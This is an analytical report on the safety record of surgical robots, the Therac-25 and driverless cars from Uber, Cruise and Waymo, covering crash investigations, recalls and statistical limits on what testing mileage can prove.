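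In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman, Leveson and colleagues collected the reports on surgical robots in an FDA database of suspected device problems. They used software to extract details from the written descriptions and reviewed the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports for 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period, so there were about six reports per 1,000 procedures.

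Many of the deaths probably had nothing to do with a robot's behaviour. The people who filed the 86 death reports up to 2012 attributed half of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by surgeons or staff, while nearly a third of the reports gave no usable cause. Malfunctions were more common in the injury reports, appearing in 254 of the 410 that the researchers reviewed.

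The category closest to unintended dangerous behaviour contains 1,078 reports, with 52 injuries and two deaths. It includes instruments that moved without the surgeon's command or would not stop moving, but also instruments that failed to work or that the system did not recognise, so fewer than 1,078 of the reports describe dangerous movements.

In another 536 reports, the robot detected a fault and displayed an error or went into a protective state. A factory arm can usually stop this way without harming anyone, but a surgical robot that stops leaves a patient in the middle of an operation. In 330 of these cases, the surgeons had to switch to another technique. In one report, an electronic component failed and the system could not recover. The surgeon continued with a hand-held camera, and the long operation that followed ended in an injury to the patient.

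The combined rate of deaths and injuries stayed at about 83 per 100,000 procedures from 2007, although the number of procedures per year grew rapidly. This could mean that experience did not make the robots safer, that the robots improved while surgeons took on harder operations, or that most of the harm came from surgery itself.

The data are not enough to answer the question, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports, and only 2% were voluntary. Malfunction rates published by individual hospitals averaged 3% of procedures, about six times the rate in the database. The number of reports also rose sharply after the manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012 and the press began covering the subject in 2013.

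The number of procedures is uncertain too. It comes from the manufacturer, and Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated the figures for 2004 to 2009 by measuring graphs in investor presentations. The database also cannot show whether robotic surgery is safer than surgery without a robot.

More recent studies cover narrower fields. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 reports on robots for hip replacement between 2017 and 2021. Hardware failures during surgery made up 56% of the events. The review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* still describes the 2000–2013 data as the most comprehensive.

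### Tighter rules

The FDA repeatedly required changes to AECL's repair plan for the Therac-25 and insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. One FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test results seemed to show that its fix for the editing fault did not work. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and it repeated the tests. According to Leveson and Turner, the FDA and Canadian regulators also had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment with the machine, advice that stood until August 1987.

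At the time of the Therac-25 accidents, American law required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. Clinics learned about one another's problems mostly by word of mouth, and AECL told at least two of them that there had been none elsewhere. An amendment in 1990 extended the reporting duty to hospitals, and the FDA added software to its procedures and guidelines.

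It is much harder to say how many accidents the changes prevented. A government study from before the amendment estimated that the FDA heard of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals, so there is no reliable earlier rate for comparison. A duty to report also increases the number of known accidents, even if the machines become safer. The surgical-robot data begin a decade after the amendment and cannot show what would have happened without it.

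Engineers continued to rely on software for safety, the design habit behind the overdoses, after these reforms. In *The Therac-25*, a 2017 follow-up, Leveson wrote that where engineers still used hardware backups, software often controlled them.

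## Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023, two crashes in situations the design had not covered

AECL left independent safety circuits out of the Therac-25 because its computer could do the safety checks. Uber made a similar choice with its self-driving test cars, which were Volvo XC90s fitted with Uber's sensors and software. The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's engineers disabled it whenever their software was driving. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

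Unlike the Therac-25's software, a driverless car's software is usually part trained and part hand-written. Perception software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) to find nearby objects and label each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian and so on. Prediction software estimates where each object will go, and planning software chooses the car's path and speed. Developers generally train the perception software, because nobody can write down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, but they have often written much of the rest by hand. A dangerous error can therefore come from either kind of software, or from the way the two interact.

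### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. Uber allowed its software to brake at up to 7 metres per second per second, which could have stopped the car in about 28 metres.

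Over the next few seconds, the software's label for Herzberg and its prediction of her movement kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Driving along the next lane and standing still, alternating |
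| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path |

To predict where an object would go, the software combined its past positions with a goal typical of that type of object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but each time the software reclassified her, it lost the earlier positions that showed her moving.

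Uber had also not properly planned for people who cross a road away from a crossing. The software did not assign such pedestrians the goal of reaching the other side. It could still have predicted Herzberg's path from her speed and direction, but only if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

The NTSB refers to machine learning only in general terms and does not list which parts Uber had trained. The unstable labels probably came from a trained classifier, which had to label a person in a dark coat walking beside a bicycle at night. The rules about goals and past positions look hand-written. Neither part was necessarily fatal on its own. A series of positions shows that something is crossing the road whatever its label, so the changing labels would have mattered much less if the software had kept the positions. The rule that discarded past positions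 when the label changed would have done little harm if the labels had been steady, so someone who read it in isolation might have found nothing wrong with it.

### A second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software had correctly placed Herzberg in the car's path, but avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed. For such emergencies, Uber had built in a one-second delay during which the software would not brake. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it expected the human operator to take over in a real emergency. But the software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

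The car covered about 19 metres in that second. After that, the software was designed to brake hard only if doing so could still avoid the collision completely. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

If the car had instead braked at 7 metres per second per second from the start of the delay, it would have slowed to about 17 mph by the time it reached her. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the actual speed would have been higher, but a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact. This part of the failure came from the rule, not from training, and anyone who read the rule could have worked out what the car would do when a collision was already unavoidable.

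The Volvo's own system had no such rule. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

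### The operator

The remaining safeguard was the woman in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and it gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

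It also listed Uber's management among the contributing factors. Research on automation has consistently found that people are poor at watching a machine for rare failures, and that they get worse as the failures become rarer. Safety drivers therefore become less dependable as the software improves.

Uber had weakened this safeguard further in the autumn of 2017, when it cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, including Cruise, used two. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

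### Testing on a public road

Pinker writes that good engineers test a technology before they implement it, but Herzberg died during Uber's testing. A defender could fairly reply that the software was unfinished and not on sale, so her death is no evidence about finished robots. But testing a heavy machine in a public place also endangers people who have not agreed to take part, and Pinker's argument counts testing only as a source of safety.

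Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission or submit a safety plan. In December 2018, nine months after the crash, the NTSB told the US Department of Transportation that manufacturers cannot prove a new technology safe by trying it out on the road. It called for a way to define a system's safety before road trials begin.

Uber had done plenty of road testing, including about 50,000 trips on this route. If none of those trips involved hitting a pedestrian, the 3/*n* rule puts the risk below about one in 17,000 trips. A fleet making 400 such trips a day could hit somebody every six weeks without contradicting that record. Even that limit overstates what the trips showed about the software, since human operators were there to intervene.

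Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing the road outside designated crossings, a situation Uber had left out of its software. The company's training course had prepared operators for it with motorised dummies that stepped out in front of the car.

### A person under the car in San Francisco

Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, was ten years old when one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street on 2 October 2023. It had carried passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2021. Before the accident, its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. By the 3/*n* rule, this supports a pedestrian injury rate below about one in 1.7 million miles.

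Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to a California regulator, with parts of the technical analysis blacked out.

The woman was crossing 5th Street against the signal. A Nissan with a human driver, in the lane next to the Cruise car, hit her at about 22 mph and carried her along before throwing her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, 0.78 seconds after she landed. It had begun braking only in the last quarter of a second before impact.

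According to Exponent, the car would have had to start braking as she landed to miss her, and a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Cruise's software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software did not account for the possible effects of that collision, such as throwing her into the next lane.

The second part of the accident is harder to excuse. The car ran over the woman with its left front wheel, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath it, reaching 7.7 mph.

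The car did this because it mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. Its collision rules required an emergency stop after a frontal impact. After a side impact, which they ranked as less severe, the car was to pull over to the outermost lane. The software used the object's last tracked position to work out which side had been hit, but the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane.

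Even then the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabeled in Cruise's digital map, and the software kept searching for a place to stop.

The Cruise car came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting the woman. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others and the monitoring software treated this as a malfunction, not because the car had detected a person. A camera on the left side had shown her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

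### What the Cruise rules depended on

Exponent describes Cruise's prediction stage as a deep-learning model, a large trained network. The perception stage, which lost track of the woman as she tumbled, was probably trained too. The choice between an emergency stop and pulling over seems to have followed rules and thresholds that engineers set.

Cruise's engineers had anticipated that the software might mislabel objects. Their collision rules treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so a wrong label could not lead to a milder response. Exponent concluded that the software's trouble classifying the woman therefore played no part in the dragging. The written rules made up for a weakness in a trained part of the system, but they still relied on perception for the woman's position, which was wrong.

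No single response is safe after every collision. Pulling over is sensible after a minor one because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash, whereas a factory arm is safe once it has no power. Staying put after a scrape with a parked van may be a nuisance, but pulling over with someone under the car is terrible. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out more.

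### Management at Cruise

The NTSB could connect Uber's management decisions directly to its crash, while the published findings about Cruise's management mostly concern the days after the Cruise crash. Neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent assessed Cruise's safety processes as a whole, so we cannot tell from their reports whether better management would have led to a better collision rule.

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings that day with the mayor's office and with state and federal road regulators, Cruise's representatives tried to play a full video of the accident but did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that Cruise intended to mislead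 them. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators.

Cruise says in its statement that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. A federal safety recall followed. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

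Dan Luu, in a commentary on the Quinn Emanuel report, thinks that the behaviour it condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. If he is right, the argument from careful development is weaker, because regulators and rival companies can learn from an accident only if they hear what happened. AECL's customers suffered from the same kind of silence in the 1980s.

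### Would more time have helped?

Uber founded its self-driving division in 2015, only about three years before the crash, but it already had the information it needed to notice the problem, since its operators kept encountering people who crossed the road away from crossings. In a simulation of the crash, a version of the software from September 2018, six months after Herzberg's death, predicted her path correctly. The repair apparently took a few months once somebody had decided that it mattered. A slower company might have noticed the problem, but three more years would probably not have produced the repair without that decision.

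Cruise is a better test of the claim than Uber, because it had spent much longer on development and driven much further. Another year of ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the fault harmlessly, since the situation requires a person under the car, which on a public street means someone has been hurt.

Cruise's engineers could have staged this kind of accident without foreseeing that a Nissan would throw a pedestrian sideways. It would have been enough to ask what the car does when someone is underneath it, and then test this with a dummy in various positions. People can end up under cars in many ways, so the question depends less on hindsight than the details of this accident suggest. More development time helps if engineers spend it on questions like this.

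The two crashes show that a long development process can miss a situation that was common, as in Uber's crash in Tempe, or at least imaginable, as in Cruise's. Two crashes are too few to measure how dangerous driverless cars are on average. That requires a much larger record, such as Waymo's.

### Diagnosis and repair

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that investigators worked out what went wrong in both cases. AECL's engineers tried for a day to reproduce Malfunction 54 and could not, whereas these cars recorded their speeds, labels and plans many times a second. Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and made the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that the Volvo's braking system could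 stay on, and it put a second person back in each car.

In Uber's simulation, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is fairly strong evidence that Uber had fixed that fault, but weaker evidence that the car had become safe, because Uber ran the simulation itself on a case it already understood. When Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, and it reported no increase in false alarms at that speed. But it had introduced the delay for cars driving at up to 45 mph, and the slower tests could not show whether needless hard braking would return at higher speeds.

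Uber made wrong labels less dangerous by keeping each object's past positions, without having to make its perception software perfect. Engineers could check that change by reading the code. A similar repair for Cruise would make the car stay where it is after hitting anything that might be a person, until a human has looked through its cameras. Some cars would then block traffic unnecessarily. But Cruise already had remote staff in Arizona who received the first reports of accidents, and according to interview notes that Quinn Emanuel could not verify, one of them had seen and heard the bumps.

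## Waymo, the longest development and the largest record

Among the companies that run driverless cars, Waymo comes closest to the careful developer Pinker describes. It started in 2009 as a project inside Google and opened its driverless taxi service to the public eleven years later. Its cars have since driven enough miles for statisticians to compare them with human drivers. Waymo's record is probably the strongest evidence for Pinker's argument.

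### Eleven years to the first public ride

Before it took the human out of the driver's seat, Waymo tested its cars on public roads with an employee ready to take over. Its engineers also staged awkward situations on closed courses and ran the software through simulated traffic, where they could repeat one situation thousands of times without endangering anyone.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat common human mistakes, but weaker evidence about mistakes that people do not make, because engineers can simulate only the situations they have seen or thought of.

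The public service grew one city at a time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024. Waymo took longer to offer freeway rides. A California regulator allowed it to use freeways in March 2024, and a spokesperson promised a "careful and incremental" expansion, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area* reports that the public got its first freeway rides in November 2025.

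Waymo also writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The company lists the ways its cars could cause harm, sets criteria for accepting the remaining risk, and checks each new version of the software before release. Waymo itself decides whether to release it, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, does not approve vehicles in advance (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025).

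The stated goal of the safety case is an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo therefore claims only that its testing makes accidents acceptably rare.

### Comparing the cars with human drivers

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) published results for more than 220 million rider-only miles, which are miles with no human at the wheel. Up to the end of March, its cars had been in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Three months later the total had reached 271.3 million miles, and Waymo gives these rates:

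| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |

The first row works out at three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo has to estimate the human crash rates, because nobody records every crash or every mile. It starts with police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes, so it weights each area by how much its own cars drive there. It also raises the injury figure, because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this last adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.56 and the reduction in injury crashes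 would still be about 74%.

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, rather than the number of crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo's rate is like the individual driver's because it counts only the miles its own cars drive. Using crashes per mile for human drivers would make them look almost twice as safe as they are.

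Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied these methods to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, dividing the crashes into eleven types. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Newer data, divided the same way, show that the improvement varies by crash type. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had 404. They injured pedestrians in seven crashes, compared with 93 for human drivers. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers.

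The comparison has several weaknesses, some of which Waymo lists itself:

- The human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones. An alert, sober driver would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.
- The figures do not allow for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.
- Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. This probably explains little of the difference, since airbags inflate in empty cars too and those crashes fell just as far.
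- Waymo counts a crash as serious only after checking the police report, and it marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get one in time.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, describes one from October 2025. A routing error sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Police records also omit human drivers who cause crashes without contact, so the comparison treats both sides equally, but it does not count a kind of danger that a stationary robot can create.

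### Outside checks

IIHS made its own comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Until a rule change in 2025, driverless-car companies had to report minor scrapes that most people would not report to the police. The researchers therefore counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported. They found 64 for Waymo's cars over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers had. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

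Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. The San Francisco figure may understate Waymo's advantage. Waymo had stopped displaying a similar comparison the year before, saying that Californian police records miss many crashes that damage only property and so make human drivers there look safer than they are (Waymo 2025). Removing an unflattering measure warrants some suspicion, but Waymo left the data available for download.

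IIHS could not check any other company in this way, because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage. Even this study relied on Waymo's mileage figures and the companies' own crash reports. According to the study, the federal reporting system is too poor to monitor a large expansion.

Understanding AI read Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. When the Waymo car contributed to a crash, the mistake was nearly always too much caution, such as stopping in a bad place. This helps explain why rear-end crashes have fallen least.

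This record is strong evidence that long and careful development can make a complicated robot much less dangerous than the people it replaces, but accidents continue. At Waymo's current rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week will have two or three injury crashes a week, most of them probably someone else's fault. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in the city tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, even though its crash rate per mile was falling.

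### Deaths and the 3/*n* rule

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and the 3/*n* rule shows how much driving it takes to learn anything about them. If *p* is the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile, the rule follows from setting the chance of *n* clean miles to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a very small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

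Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads at the time had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

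Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to RAND's figure, but they include at least one death. On 19 January 2025 an empty Waymo car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco with another car behind it. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an SUV ran into them at high speed and caused a six-car pile-up that killed one person.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but it includes them among the three serious ones. The comparison must therefore include between one and three fatal crashes, unless another was left out because its police report is missing. At least one more fatal crash has happened since. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's data do not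 include this crash because they end in June and cover five areas other than Dallas.

For a record with deaths in it, the 3 in the rule has to increase. If a car should have *m* fatal crashes on average over some distance, the chance of seeing one or none is e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*). This falls to 5% when *m* is 4.74, so after one fatal crash the limit is 4.74/*n*. Similar sums give the other rows:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Limit on the average number | Limit per 100 million miles | Miles needed to reach 1.09 |
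|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Waymo cannot yet show from its mileage alone that its cars are involved in fewer deaths than the average American vehicle. The company agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes.

This test disadvantages Waymo in two ways. RAND's figure counts deaths, whereas the table counts every fatal crash a Waymo car is involved in, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The table also includes the San Francisco crash, in which the Waymo car was waiting at a red light and had not behaved dangerously. Someone measuring only how often Waymo's software causes a death could reasonably exclude that crash, but would then have to decide who was at fault in every other crash too.

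By the same arithmetic, the record on serious injuries looks solid. Waymo's cars had three serious-injury crashes, which puts the upper limit on the average number at 7.75. Human drivers would have had 58, so even at that limit Waymo's cars have 87% fewer.

No company could have gathered this evidence before release. Waymo drove only about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and it got most of its miles by running a taxi service. Its tests before release may have given its engineers good reasons to expect a low rate of serious crashes, but Waymo measured the rate by running the public service. Waymo defends releasing its cars before measuring this rate by citing another RAND study, which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That may well be right, but it is a case for accepting some accidents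 sooner and doesn't support the idea that testing eliminates accidents before release.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving past it

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature that kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved the car on.

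The prediction method was probably trained and the feature for priority vehicles was probably written by hand, although Waymo does not specify this. The feature had been in the cars before without causing this behaviour, but that record depended on the rest of the system, and Waymo had changed one part of that system. The code that AECL moved from the Therac-20 to the Therac-25 also had a record that depended on the system around it.

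NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* (2025) notes that Waymo's software passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025. An update introduced the fault after sixteen years of development. More development usually removes faults, but each change can also introduce one.

This limits what we can conclude from the mileage. The faulty release was in wide use for about seven weeks, from mid-September to early November. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reports, it drove about 14 million miles. Human drivers would have had about three serious-injury crashes over that distance, so software as dangerous as a human driver would still have a 5% chance of having none. Few releases stay on the road long enough to build up a convincing safety record. The 271 million miles combine many releases, so they are better evidence about how Waymo develops software than about the version in its cars today.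 The crash figures also don't reflect the school-bus fault, because none of the cars hit anyone.

### The repair and the later violations

Waymo responded to this fault much faster than AECL did to the overdoses. Its own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and drove on. Engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars. After the update, the software no longer ranked getting out of the way above staying still for a school bus. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the cars were now better than human drivers in this respect.

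But the August release cannot explain every case. Atlanta's school district had reported six violations, the first in May. Austin's district had recorded 19 since the school year began and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault.

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district counted at least five more violations after Waymo had assured the district of a fix.

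A case on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. An empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. Waymo's software can send a question to a remote assistant in uncertain cases. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the question as "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

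Here the human backup undid the software's correct decision, whereas in Tempe Uber's safety driver failed to correct the software. Waymo could instead require a car that has stopped for a possible school bus to wait until the bus leaves, whatever the assistant answers. Some cars would then get stuck beside parked buses.

Five human drivers passed the same bus while it was loading. This gives Peña's comparison some support, since drivers break this law often, but one bus stop is not enough to show whether they break it more often than Waymo's cars do.

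In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a repair has worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo completed the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

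That reply has some merit. Waymo's cars committed about 1.5 violations a week in Austin in the autumn of 2025, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. At that rate, they would have committed about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026. A fall from 30 to zero is far too large to be luck. But it could be partly because Waymo drove less near schools, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act. If the improvement is real, it came at least four months after the repair that Peña had described as sufficient.

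### A child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit the child, causing minor injuries. AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child* reprints a statement in which Waymo said that the software detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The company believes a human driver would have reacted later and hit the child at about 14 mph, according to bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*, a Ukrainian news report. If so, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driver.

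This is Waymo's own estimate, and it covers only what happened after the child appeared. NHTSA is also examining whether the car was cautious enough for its surroundings before then. NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* (2026) records that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

A slightly lower speed would have made a large difference. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance in which this car slowed from 17 mph to 6 would have been enough to stop it completely from about 16. The real figures are less exact, and the child was moving too. The car reacted quickly, but whether it should have been going more slowly past a line of parked vehicles outside a school is a separate question.

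### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo introduced freeway driving slowly, but its cars still drove into freeway construction zones. On 11 April 2026 one car drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did the same on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Jacobs reports in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working.

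Waymo suspended freeway rides and in June recalled the software in 3,871 cars, a number that NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirms. It said the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second possibility resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases one sensible aim overrode another that mattered more. A programmer can check each aim separately without noticing what happens when they conflict.

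A recall in May had concerned a different failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how cars that detected a flooded lane on faster roads might slow down but not stop. An empty car had driven into floodwater in San Antonio.

Waymo updated its software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department acted because the incidents had recurred despite Waymo's earlier corrections.

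The excellent crash figures are consistent with this judgement because they cover only surface streets. Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to make a comparison on freeways. A car that is very safe on streets where it has driven hundreds of millions of miles can still be unsafe on a nearby freeway, where speeds are higher and workers may be standing behind a row of cones.

Defenders of the argument could point out that nobody was hurt in any of the construction zones before the company and the regulator took the cars off the freeways. Correction after release worked roughly as Pinker describes, which is a real improvement on the Therac-25. But with both the school buses and the freeways, Waymo found a fault, repaired it, announced the repair and then had similar incidents again, so the public's safety during those months depended partly on luck.

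Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction before something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished that repair on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the repair. It had stopped driverless freeway trips throughout the United States but told CBS News it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

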